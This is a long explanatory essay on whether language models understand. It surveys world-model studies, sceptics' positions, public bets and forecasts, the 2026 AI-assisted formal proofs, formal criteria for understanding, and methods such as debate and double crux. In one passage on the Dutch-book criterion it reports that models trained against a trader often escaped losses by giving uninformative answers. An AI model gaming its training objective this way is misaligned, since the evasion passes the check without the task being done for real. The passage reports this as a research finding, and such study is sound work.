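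Their first example is Douglas Hofstadter's imagined computer made of falling dominoes, which tests whether a number is prime. When someone sets up 641 dominoes as the input, one particular domino never falls. A world model of the dominoes can be used to predict this and to explain that the domino stays up because none of its neighbours fall. But the illuminating explanation is that 641 is prime, which is not a fact about any domino.

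The second example is mathematical proof. A system could check that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones without being able to identify the key idea or say why anyone would try that approach. The third comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. Niels Bohr proposed that electrons can occupy only certain orbits around an atom's nucleus. In Popper's view, a person who could picture these orbits perfectly still wouldn't understand the theory without knowing that Bohr wanted to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies.

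These examples show that having a world model of one thing doesn't mean understanding everything connected with it. One reply is that the world model could include more, such as the fact that 641 is prime. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if any abstract idea can count as part of a world model, the notion explains less and becomes harder to refute. Their warning is fair for the general notion but doesn't apply to specific claims. Researchers could look for a representation of "prime" in a network, edit it and see whether the network's predictions about the dominoes change accordingly, as they did with the Othello board.

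The abilities in the other two examples can also be tested in the ordinary way, by asking a chatbot for the key step in an unfamiliar proof or what problem Bohr was trying to solve. If it answers well, Gupta and Pruthi's argument gives a sceptic no reason to deny that it understands. But the proponent would then be relying on its answers as well as its world model, which again raises the question of whether it reached those answers through shortcuts.

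### Which sceptical claims survive

These studies count most heavily against the claim that a network trained to predict sequences can only collect surface statistics. Othello-GPT is a clear counterexample, and one is enough to refute a claim about all such networks. The studies also weaken the assumption in Bender and Koller's octopus argument that the octopus would have to memorise endless pairs of messages and replies. A network that turns months into numbers and adds them uses a much more compact method.

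A more moderate sceptic could say that models sometimes build such structures but mostly rely on shortcuts. The evidence doesn't refute this, because researchers choose which calculations to trace and tend to report the ones they can understand. Tracing a random sample of a model's answers would be a better test. The claim that models become unreliable in unfamiliar conditions also has some support, because the taxi model with the good map lost track of its location mainly on the kinds of rides that were rare in its training.

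Evidence of a world model inside a network does not answer arguments that no internal structure could ever supply meaning. Nissani describes two communities that live in different worlds but produce identical texts, and the same could happen with Othello. If another game, with different pieces, produced exactly the same lists of moves, a network trained on that game would have the same activations as one trained on Othello, and nothing inside it would make it a model of one game rather than the other. Mandelkern and Linzen could accept this and still hold that a model's words refer, because they think reference depends on the history of the words. On either view, finding a world model is almost no evidence for or against reference.

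Other sceptics have more reason to care about what researchers find. Melanie Mitchell, for example, doubts that language models have the world models needed for new situations. If a series of interventions showed that a leading model built such representations for unfamiliar problems and relied on them to solve those problems, that would be direct evidence against her view.

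## What each side has said would change its mind

It is useful to know what people said before they saw a result, because afterward they can explain away almost anything. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) asked readers who believe that language models have a fundamental limit to name something specific that no model will ever do, and to admit they were wrong if one does it. Gary Marcus had done something similar in 2022, after Elon Musk said he expected artificial general intelligence by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus listed five tasks that he thought AI would still be unable to do in 2029. In December 2024 he agreed on a similar bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. They published the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*

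The table also includes some statements by people whose views earlier sections described.

| Who and when | What would count | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller, 2020 | Against them: a model trained only on text can complete "Three plus five equals" | GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers the same year |
| Browning and LeCun, 2022 | Against them: a system trained on language alone comes close to human intelligence | No clean test, since the leading systems also train on other data |
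| Marcus, 2022 | Against him: one AI system can do three of five tasks in 2029 | Open; one task looks achievable already |
| Hinton, after PaLM's success in 2022 | For understanding: a model can say why a joke is funny | PaLM could for some jokes; later models still explained puns that weren't there |
| Marcus and Brundage, 2024 | For Brundage: AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. For Marcus: it can't | Open |
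| Carlini, 2025 | Against very fast progress: nobody shows, within a year or two, how to train new models on the output of current ones | By his own account, researchers had almost done so when he wrote |

Bender and Koller's prediction and Hinton's criterion are about understanding. The other statements are about intelligence or progress in general, so someone could be wrong about one of them without having to change their mind about understanding.

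### Marcus's tasks

The tasks in the letter to Musk were following a film, answering questions about a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and converting proofs from mathematical papers into a form a computer can check. Marcus offered to bet $100,000. Within a week Vivek Wadhwa and others had raised the stake to $500,000, but Musk had not replied. Musk later predicted that AI would be smarter than any single person by about the end of 2025. Marcus bet against that too, and he reports in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. *2025 in AI predictions* rates Musk's forecast "mostly false", but notes that AI's uneven abilities make the forecast hard to evaluate.

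In the bet with Brundage, Marcus stakes $2,000 and Brundage $20,000, and the winner chooses which charity receives Brundage's money. The bet favours Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 20/22, or about 91 per cent. A panel of judges will decide the result, and they can count a task as feasible even if nobody has done it, provided that it would require no more than about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. The tasks can be split between systems, but using ten separate systems would not count.

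Nobody seems to have published a scoring of the ten tasks in 2026, so the assessments here are provisional.

| Task | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without inventing anything | No ruling yet |
| Answer questions about a new novel, including what the text only implies | No ruling yet; forecasters expected success before 2030 |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions | No ruling yet |
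| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | No ruling yet |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | No ruling yet |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description | Within reach in size, but perhaps not in reliability |
| Write Pulitzer-quality books with little or no human involvement | No ruling yet |
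| Write Oscar-quality screenplays with little or no human involvement | No ruling yet |
| Make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement | Doubtful; the most famous result of 2026 had a good deal of human guidance |
| Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | Very probably feasible, though nobody seems to have run the agreed test |

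The agreed test for the proof task is to convert 20 out of 20 papers, from different areas of mathematics, into computer-readable form. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (November 2026) links to instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can use to check their own results, so cost shouldn't be an obstacle. Someone still has to confirm that the computer-readable theorem means the same as the original, and Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a catalogue of AI-converted papers, states that its own entries still need this check.

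Whether AI can do the programming task depends on how often it must succeed to count as doing it "reliably". Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time on some easy-to-check tasks that would take a person years. It forecast a 90% success rate only for tasks that would take a person hours or days.

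If AI fails to produce the books, the screenplays and the scientific discoveries, it can complete at most seven tasks, and Marcus wins. Brundage therefore needs AI to do at least one of these things, which very few people achieve. In an early snapshot of Metaculus' forecasting question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, forecasters gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning, even though they thought it 96 per cent likely that AI would do at least three of the 2022 tasks before 2030. Brundage's need for such a rare success may explain why.

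The film and novel tasks come closest to testing understanding, and Marcus had proposed the film task as a "comprehension challenge" in 2014. But Brundage could win the bet even if AI failed both tasks, or lose it even if AI succeeded at both, so the judges' rulings on those two tasks will be better evidence about understanding than the outcome of the bet.

### Claims that are hard to test

Browning and LeCun claim that a system trained on language alone will never come close to human intelligence. The claim has no time limit, so no amount of waiting can confirm it. A system that did come close would refute it, but the two sides would first have to agree on what counts as close. They would also have to agree on whether a model still learns from "language alone" if developers reward it for correct answers to written problems.

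By the time Hinton described explaining jokes as a long-standing criterion for understanding, PaLM had already met it. A criterion recalled after a success is weaker evidence than one recorded beforehand. It is also unclear whether he would have counted a failure as evidence against understanding. Anyone who takes good explanations of jokes as proof of understanding should also say what GPT-4o's "ukulele" mistake shows about it.

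Agüera y Arcas claimed that statistics amount to understanding, but he named no failure that would lead him to withdraw the claim. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues also named none when they claimed that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI, and there is no agreed number of mistakes that would refute them.

Mitchell's example of the dishwasher with two red buttons describes an ability that could be tested in a model, but it doesn't specify how well a model must do to pass. Chollet was more definite, since he proposed his grid puzzles as a test in advance and then accepted o3's high score on them as a breakthrough.

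Supporters of AI have made many forecasts with deadlines, and several have failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted only one of five settled forecasts as correct, the one about a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. Hinton's warning that AI would make radiologists obsolete was among the misses. But the site chooses "the loudest" predictions and marks them wrong if they come true late. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most groups, including AI researchers, had expected too little. Company leaders were the only group that had been too optimistic, and the difference was slight.

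A failed prediction about when AI will do something rarely commits anyone to a conclusion about whether language models understand, because the forecaster can say that the event will come later. In 2026, that was sometimes right. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Aidan McLau gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. (The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of these problems.) No model did so that year, but OpenAI released a proof for one of them in September 2026.

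### The mathematics of 2026

In the same month, Anthropic announced that one of its models had written a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. The proof is in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The proof has more than 13.4 million lines, and the model produced it in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year, £1 million grant to formalise a more modern proof, ran the check himself, and the proof passed.

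Buzzard wrote in his blog post Xena's *FLT* (2026) that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about Fermat's Last Theorem from the work, because it follows a proof from the 1990s. He was still excited, because it showed that AI can turn thousands of pages of human argument into a form a computer can check. Marcus thought AI would still lack this ability in 2029.

In October the company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Alonso (2026), in *Weekly reads*, describes the classification's proof as the longest in the history of mathematics. According to Axiom, the work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. The AI therefore can't have merely copied those arguments. Lean would have rejected a faulty step whether or not the AI understood the error, but rejecting it would not have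 supplied a step that worked.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis concerns how many prime numbers there are up to any number n. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by imagining that each whole number x has an independent chance of 1/ln(x) of being prime. The true count stays very close to what this would give, with an error not much larger than the square root of n. (The title of his post was a joke at the expense of people who call models parrots, which he had to explain after readers took it seriously.)

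The proof consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean, and the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed it the next day. Alpöge first said a written version would take more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke and that the real length is 60,000 pages.

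These results differ as evidence. For Fermat's theorem, the model could follow a proof that people had already written. Nobody had published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the model can't have memorised one. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that, as recently as July, forecasts on Metaculus put the proof in the 2040s. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, and who argues that people could previously suspect AI of solving whichever famous problems happened to be easy for it. That explanation doesn't work for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance for decades. But they named it as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI, not as a test of understanding.

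### How the sceptics replied

Marcus calls the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it is a sign of AGI. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work over several months. He adds that it relied on Lean and a two-million-line library of mathematics that people had built over years, and that other fields have nothing similar. He compares the result to Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 but was of little use for anything else.

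Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz quotes, partly supports this. He had noticed how two ideas could be combined in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude to the right version of the real problem. But he also writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". In one case, Claude suggested how many times to repeat a certain construction, a choice he thought would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He says there were tens of such moments. Lean doesn't explain them, because it checks proofs and doesn't suggest ideas. Independent mathematicians could judge how much he and Claude each contributed by reading the record of their exchanges.

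The comparison with Deep Blue is also imperfect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas people use Claude and its related models for all kinds of work. However, the method may not carry over to other fields, because it depends on being able to check every answer.

The sociologist Harry Collins had argued in September that mathematics was the wrong place to look for evidence. His paper *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* distinguishes closed problems, where everyone agrees on the rules and the data, from frontier science, where researchers still have to decide what counts as data. Collins counts mathematical problems as closed, and he accepts that computers can make real discoveries in closed domains, including ones that people could never make. To illustrate the difference, he gives the example of BACON, a 1980s program that supposedly rediscovered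 Kepler's laws of planetary motion. In his view, BACON found a pattern in figures that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to separate the data from the noise.

Collins also argues that English belongs to the people who speak it, so no individual controls how it develops. Each scientific speciality likewise has its own language, which newcomers learn by spending time with its members. He says models imitate this membership very well by analysing text, but scientists at the frontier of their field need to invent new language together to describe what they find.

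Collins doesn't require consciousness. He writes that everyone he has ever met might be a zombie without inner experience, and that zombies who imitate people that well are "good enough for me". His answer to whether anyone can build one is "Not yet". Evidence could therefore change his mind in a way that Bender and Koller's definition of understanding doesn't allow. For example, if a model working with physicists on puzzling measurements proposed a new distinction between signal and noise, and other laboratories adopted both the distinction and the model's name for it, Collins would have to explain why that wasn't a contribution to the language of the field. He doesn't set out such a test himself.

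Others object to treating a computer-checked proof as enough. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give mathematicians insight and be something they can grasp and share. The Association for Human Mathematics declares in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human can reasonably claim to understand the proof document. Aaronson expects the proof to stand but thinks mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can reconstruct its ideas for themselves, which could take years.

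These complaints are about whether people understand the proof, not whether Claude does. A mathematician who works alone for a decade may understand a proof that nobody else can follow. But the complaints do suggest a useful test, in which mathematicians ask Claude for a short account of why the proof works and see whether that account helps them solve related problems. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument a great deal. If Claude could do that itself and pick out the central ideas, it would be much better evidence of understanding than 60,000 correct pages.

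Some sceptics have no reason to reply, because they never tied their view to performance. Nissani's argument about two communities with identical texts and Crane's view that only an organism can have a mind are both compatible with a machine proving the Riemann hypothesis. Hanna and Bender (2025) say in *The Myth of AGI* that the term "AGI" has no precise meaning, so a claim to have reached it wouldn't impress them.

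### Moving the goalposts and correcting a test

When sceptics reject a test that a model has passed, people accuse them of moving the goalposts. Sometimes the accusation is fair, but a test can also turn out to measure the wrong thing. For example, BERT passed an argument test by relying on the word "not", so Niven and Kao were right to change the test.

The date of an objection helps show whether it was invented to deal with the Riemann proof. Marcus's condition was not, since he and Brundage had already written in 2024 that a scientific discovery would count only with "little or no human involvement". Collins excluded mathematics two months before the proof, although after OpenAI's announcement about the other Millennium problem. De Toffoli and Duede wrote after the proof and openly suggest that the flood of AI proofs might lead mathematicians to rethink what they want from a proof, but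 mathematicians had similar worries in 1976, when a computer helped to prove that four colours are enough for any map.

The terms of a test can also change before anyone passes it. Marcus and Brundage made their proof task easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. The 20 papers may now rely only on results that are in a computer-checked library, or that can be added with a limited amount of extra reading. This corrected a flaw, since a system might otherwise have failed because of gaps in the library. In June 2024 Marcus made the offer to Musk harder to win by requiring a single system to do all three tasks. He marked and dated the addition, and it fits the original letter, which said that one or two successes would not show that AI was general. Still, someone who had accepted the bet in 2022 could reasonably have objected.

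We can also ask what the critic would have said if the model had failed. Marcus listed converting proofs among the things AI would not be able to do in 2029, a prediction his post about the Riemann proof doesn't mention. If he would have treated continued failure as support for his view, success has to count against it to some extent. The success shows that he underestimated AI on a task he chose himself, though one success out of five doesn't lose him the bet.

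Proponents can change their criteria too. Hanna and Bender complain that definitions of AGI vary to suit the people trying to build it. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work", while Mark Zuckerberg has said he has no short definition. If a company can choose the definition after seeing what its models do, we learn little from its announcement that AGI has arrived.

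### People who changed their minds

Carlini admits that from about 2018 to 2021 he regarded language models as "fun toys" with no practical use. He still held this view after PaLM, and reacted to its jokes with "That's cute; tell me when it can do something useful". The same jokes shocked Hinton, who had been waiting for a sign of understanding rather than a useful tool.

He changed his mind mainly because models became very useful in his own work. But he had also been fairly certain that training a model to predict the next word would not give it an internal world model, so it would remain a simple statistical predictor. When models did far more than he had expected from such a predictor, he had to give up at least part of this argument. Either the models had formed world models, or they did not need them. He doesn't settle which in the essay, so it isn't clear that he changed his mind about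 understanding. He published the essay a week before he started a job at Anthropic, and he disclosed the job.

Douglas Hofstadter's change of mind was more directly about understanding. In a 2022 article for The Economist, he described GPT-3's confident answers to absurd questions and concluded that there were no concepts behind its words. In an interview the following year, he said that recent progress was undermining some of his most basic beliefs. He had assumed that a network in which signals travel in only one direction could not produce anything like deep thinking. His earlier scepticism had therefore depended partly on this assumption, which he came to doubt because of the newer models' performance.

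Most of the other reversals in 2026 concern what AI can do. Buzzard wrote in his introduction to Taylor's article that he would not have believed it in 2024. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a researcher at the testing organisation METR, revised forecasts for the end of the year after about a month. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. A sceptic could agree with all of this and still say, as Marcus does, that the success depends on special features of mathematics.

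### Two criteria that either side could lose by

Some researchers have tried to define understanding so that a test can decide whether a model has it. In *Understanding Understanding*, Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) base their definition entirely on answers to questions. They think arguments over hidden requirements are unproductive, and parody them: "You assert that a world model is needed; I assert not".

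#### A passing grade and almost no ridiculous answers

Leyton-Brown and Shoham begin by fixing a scope, because people always understand something in particular, such as arithmetic or Buddhism. A scope is a set of questions, including natural rewordings, each with a probability of being drawn. Every answer gets a score from 0 to 1, and an answer that scores 0 is ridiculous. "I don't know" can score low or high, depending on the question. A system understands the scope if its average score reaches a passing grade, such as 0.7, and the probability of a ridiculous answer stays below a tiny limit, such as 0.001.

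Suppose two programs answer 10,000 medical questions, and the limit is 10 ridiculous answers. The first gets full marks on 9,900 and gives ridiculous answers to the other 100. Its average is 0.99, but it fails because it exceeds the limit. The second gets full marks on 6,000 and says "I don't know" to 4,000, for half a mark each. Its average is 0.8, but it passes because none of its answers were ridiculous.

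Leyton-Brown and Shoham judged that the language models of 2024 passed only in very narrow scopes, such as naming capital cities. Testers could repeat the exercise with today's models. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is ridiculous, they would have to ask about 3,000 randomly chosen questions and get no ridiculous answers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest that explanations can reduce this number, because someone who can explain an answer can answer many similar questions. That assumption is risky for language models, since Mancoridis and colleagues found that models often misused concepts they had just defined correctly.

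Marcus could probably accept this criterion. His film and novel tasks have much the same form, and he has long collected ridiculous mistakes as evidence against understanding. Proponents who rely on performance could also accept it, although they might ask whether human experts would stay below the limit. The two sides would then have to agree on the questions and on which answers are ridiculous. Someone like Mitchell, who is interested in how systems deal with new situations, would want questions unlike any in the training data. Bender and Koller could not accept the criterion, because by their definition even perfect answers would not show that a system had recovered what a speaker meant.

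#### Bets that lose whatever happens

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) uses an older idea from probability theory, the Dutch book. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. If a person's probabilities contradict each other, a trader can sell them such a set.

Suppose a model gives a 70 per cent chance that a particular bridge opened before 1900 and, when asked separately, a 45 per cent chance that it didn't. A trader sells the model two tickets, one for 70 cents that pays $1 if the bridge opened before 1900 and one for 45 cents that pays $1 if it didn't. The trader receives $1.15 and has to pay out exactly $1, for a guaranteed profit of 15 cents. If the second probability had been 30 per cent, the trader would have had no guaranteed profit.

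Under Dragonevskiy's definition, a model understands a set of terms to a degree (k, ε) if no trader who bets on at most k related claims can guarantee a profit above ε. With k = 2, the trader can bet on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim in two wordings. With k = 3, the trader can also bet on two claims and the claim that both are true. Larger values of k require consistency across longer chains of reasoning. No realistic computer or person can check every combination, so understanding in this sense always comes in degrees.

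Dragonevskiy also argues that training a model only to predict text can make it contradict itself. In one example, half of the training texts are by an author who always asserts a claim, and half are by one who always denies it. The first author writes formally 80 per cent of the time and casually the rest, and the second does the reverse. A perfect predictor will give the claim a probability of 80 per cent in a formal context and 20 per cent in a casual one. A trader could then buy a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 20 cents in a casual context, sell it back to the model for 80 cents in a formal one, and make 60 cents whether or not the claim is true. More text of the same kind would not help, because the predictions are already correct.

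One could object that the model is behaving sensibly, since style is evidence about who wrote the text. Dragonevskiy replies that a user's style is not evidence about whether a claim is true. However, the proof applies only to models trained purely on prediction, and developers now train chatbots further in ways that could make their answers more consistent.

In tests on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, traders could guarantee a profit of up to 15 cents per dollar staked, mostly by exploiting negations and changes of format. Dragonevskiy then trained models against such a trader, which reduced the profit from negations about a hundredfold. But in half of the runs, the models avoided losses by giving uninformative answers, until he added a reward for well-calibrated probabilities.

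The main weakness of the definition is that a model can meet it without knowing which claims are true. A model that answers "50 per cent" to every simple claim and its negation can't lose to a trader who bets on such pairs, and neither can one that is always certain and consistently wrong. Dragonevskiy accepts that coherence is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient. People also give probabilities that contradict each other, so a strict version of the criterion would imply that most people don't understand what they are talking about.

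A proponent who agrees with Piantadosi and Hill that meaning lies largely in the relations between concepts has some reason to accept the Dutch-book criterion, at least as part of a definition of understanding. A sceptic could use it to show that a particular model fails, but would be unlikely to accept a pass as proof that it understands, because Bender and Koller's octopus might keep all its bets about coconuts consistent and still be unable to recognise a coconut.

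## Debates, double crux and adversarial collaborations

When one side announces a criterion, it binds only that side. Opponents can also work on a disagreement together, using methods that differ in how much they must agree on beforehand. Debaters need to agree only on a question and a date. Adversarial collaboration, the strictest method, requires opponents to agree on an experiment and on what each possible result would mean.

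### Bender and Bubeck on stage

On 25 March 2025 Emily Bender and Sébastien Bubeck debated at the Computer History Museum in California whether chatbots really understand. Bubeck, who had recently moved from Microsoft to OpenAI, argued that they do. He was the lead author of the 2023 paper that claimed to find "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, based on his experiments with the model while OpenAI was still developing it. The moderator, Eliza Strickland, wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *The Great Chatbot Debate* (2025) that GPT-4's advances over earlier models made Bubeck feel that it had reached a new level of comprehension.

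The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) summarises both cases. Bender repeated her arguments that models learn only from the form of words and that users supply the meaning of the replies. She added that claims that a model understands require extraordinary evidence, and that the data needed to check them must not be hidden. If the data is hidden, a good answer may show only how closely the model fits its training data.

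Bubeck called the progress on benchmarks remarkable but didn't base his argument on it. He said that "understanding is in the eye of the beholder" and that people can judge it only by talking to a system and probing how deep it can go. He also suggested that people ask whether a chatbot had helped them understand more, instead of whether the chatbot itself understood.

The two agreed to some extent that benchmarks are poor evidence and that treating chatbots as people is unwise. They talked past each other about what would be better evidence. Bubeck relied on long, searching conversations, but Bender's main argument was that people supply the meaning in such conversations themselves, however impressive the answers. They could have looked for a question that a system without understanding would get wrong and that a third person could mark, but the museum's account mentions no such proposal.

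Bubeck's suggestion about helpfulness also moved away from the question of whether models understand. A good textbook helps people to understand chemistry without understanding any itself, so Bender could have accepted the point without changing her position. In closing, Bender urged people to refuse synthetic text in healthcare, education and law, and Bubeck urged them to find out for themselves whether chatbots were useful. But whether to use a system is a separate question from whether it understands, since a hospital could have good reasons to refuse a system that understands medicine or to use one that doesn't.

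Bubeck predicted that people would not accept a mathematical breakthrough by a language model until they could fully grasp it. The reception of the Riemann proof has so far only partly confirmed this, since a computer check satisfied some people but not others.

*The Great Chatbot Debate* (2025), the Computer History Museum's announcement of the event, said the audience would vote on the winner. Nobody seems to have published the result, and it would not show whether anyone had changed their mind, because people may vote for the side they already supported. The Munk Debates in Canada ask the audience to vote before and after the debate. In June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark debated Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell there, arguing that AI research poses an existential threat. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* reports that 67 per cent of the audience agreed with Bengio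 and Tegmark at the start, and that 92 per cent said they were prepared to change their minds. Voting before and after the museum's debate would have measured its effect on the audience, but not on Bender or Bubeck.

### An article with 25 replies

Writers have more time than debaters to find the exact step at which they disagree. The journal Behavioral and Brain Sciences publishes some articles with commentaries by other researchers and a response from the authors. One such article, *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026), argues that language models can't replace linguistic theory but can teach linguists a good deal about how people might learn and represent language.

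The exchange is therefore about what models mean for linguistics. A linguist could believe that models understand English and still think that they reveal nothing about people. But Futrell and Mahowald do address understanding in their response, where they write that it is hard to maintain that the leading models "do not understand language at all", even if they understand it differently from people.

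Their reply to what they call the String Statistics Strawman shows what a written exchange can do. They break the argument into steps:

1. Language is a formal system that generates sentences from underlying structures.
2. Language models are statistical models trained on strings of words.
3. Linguists have known since 1957 that the statistics of strings can't capture such a system.
4. Therefore, language models don't model language.

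They object to the last step. A system that learns from strings may represent more than strings, just as children hear only a stream of sound but learn more than patterns of sound. A commentary by Bolhuis and colleagues calls models "useless for linguistics" because they are probabilistic and need vast amounts of text, whereas the mind builds hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald answer that the conclusion doesn't follow even if all of this is true, since a probabilistic system can also be hierarchical. Experiments would then have to test whether a particular model is hierarchical.

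The two sides also disagreed about what makes a test fair. Murphy and colleagues had asked models to pretend that "glart" can mean a group of aliens or the action of pleasing, and then to say whether "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, reply that they aren't sure of the answer themselves, partly because it's unclear whether the verb takes an object. They add that many people would fail, and that newer versions of ChatGPT and Claude answered very well. They admit that they picked an especially fanciful example, so their reply doesn't discredit the study's other questions. Approving the questions together beforehand would have prevented this dispute.

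Another disagreement in the exchange stems from different priors. Philip Resnik imagines aliens who learn to write English by reading everything people have ever written, and asks why anyone would expect their brains to work like ours. Futrell and Mahowald accept the comparison but think it much more likely that systems facing the same problem will find similar solutions. They say that they and Resnik differ in their confidence about this and read the last few years of research differently.

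It is hard to tell whether the exchange changed anyone's mind. Futrell and Mahowald concede several limits of current research, such as its focus on English and on models that train on far more text than any child hears, but they don't change their position. They also have the last word in this format, so readers don't learn whether their response persuaded the commentators. Some commentators didn't accept Futrell and Mahowald's description of their own position. Raphaël Millière calls it "a compelling middle path", but Rawski and Heinz write that by the end "the sheep becomes a wolf".

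### Double crux

In a double crux, two people who disagree look together for a belief that would change both their minds. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques at workshops, published the method in 2016 while still experimenting with the details. Sabien's *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, describes the procedure in five steps.

*Find a disagreement.* Petra thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the best current language model understands simple systems of water tanks, pipes and valves, and Simon thinks the chance is 15 per cent. The disagreement can be a difference in confidence, like this one, or a flat contradiction.

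Petra and Simon make their disagreement concrete by defining their terms and looking for specific cases. They agree to stop saying "understands" and to ask instead whether the model has a general grasp of what depends on what. For example, a tester could describe six connected tanks, say that a valve has been closed, and ask the model which tanks will still fill.

To look for cruxes, Simon and Petra each list what would change their mind, then compare lists. Simon first says that the model has never touched water. But he admits he would say that a person who had only read about plumbing understood it, so this can't be his real reason. He actually doubts the model because he thinks it recalls similar problems from textbooks, so he would reconsider if it did well on layouts unlike any in print. Petra expects it to do well on them and would reconsider if it failed. This is a double crux because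 they disagree about how the model would do, and the result could change either one's mind.

Simon and Petra check the test by imagining each result and asking whether they would hesitate to change their minds. Simon imagines the model scoring 95 per cent and realises he would still suspect a shortcut, perhaps that the last tank mentioned in a description usually stays empty. Petra imagines the model failing and realises she would blame the length of the description. So they agree to shuffle the sentences and use no more than six tanks.

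*Repeat.* They continue until neither has a reservation left.

In Sabien's view, Petra and Simon have succeeded when both accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about the model. Here, the statements are that the model has the ability if it does well on the shuffled layouts and lacks it if it does badly. Petra and Simon can then run the test.

Probabilities can help check whether a crux is as important as someone thinks. Suppose Simon gives the model a 40 per cent chance of doing well. If that result would convince him completely, he should already think there is at least a 40 per cent chance that the model has the ability, but he said 15 per cent. With those numbers, a good result could raise his confidence to at most 0.15/0.40, or 37.5 per cent, so he must have other reasons for doubt that he hasn't mentioned. This will be common among experts, whose opinions usually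 rest on many considerations.

The method also fails if one person's reason is something the other already accepts. Suppose Simon had insisted that nobody understands water without having touched it. Petra already agrees that the model has never touched water, so that fact couldn't be a double crux. They would disagree only about whether understanding requires touch, which no test of the model could settle. They would at least have discovered this within an hour, whereas published arguments about the octopus have continued for six years.

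There is little evidence about how well the method works. Sabien describes it as tentative and says it "has yet to receive formal study". Dan, who worked at CFAR, posted figures from workshops at which pairs of participants chose a disagreement and had about 20 minutes to work on it. Of 124 people, 49 per cent said they had found a double crux. Participants rated the value of the conversation at 7.82 out of 10 on average, with an average of 8.08 among those who had found a double crux and 7.56 among those who hadn't, so much of the value may have come from having a careful conversation. Nobody measured whether the participants changed their minds, and no comparison group discussed its disagreements in the ordinary way.

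### The protocol of an adversarial collaboration

Petra and Simon would still have to run their test, and each might find fault with it afterwards. An adversarial collaboration is meant to prevent this. According to Clark (2022), in a presentation for the American Society for Nutrition, the opponents must design the study together so that both consider it fair, commit to conditions under which they would be wrong, and publish the results whatever they are.

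The online article *adversarial collaboration* describes a protocol that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman developed while working on a dispute with Ralph Hertwig. They disagreed about why many people judge it more likely that a certain woman is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people were judging by how well each description fitted the woman, while Hertwig thought they didn't read "and" as the experimenters intended. The two ran joint experiments with Barbara Mellers as a neutral arbiter, who settled arguments about the design. Their dispute was partly about the word "and", which was in the test materials, so they could vary the wording and see whether people's answers changed.

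Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, asked people who had taken part in adversarial collaborations about the experience. Most found it harder than ordinary research, mainly because they had to agree on the methods in advance. Serious conflicts were rare. The participants recommended an arbiter whom both sides trust and a written agreement that serves "almost as a contract". One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which, so she couldn't favour either side.

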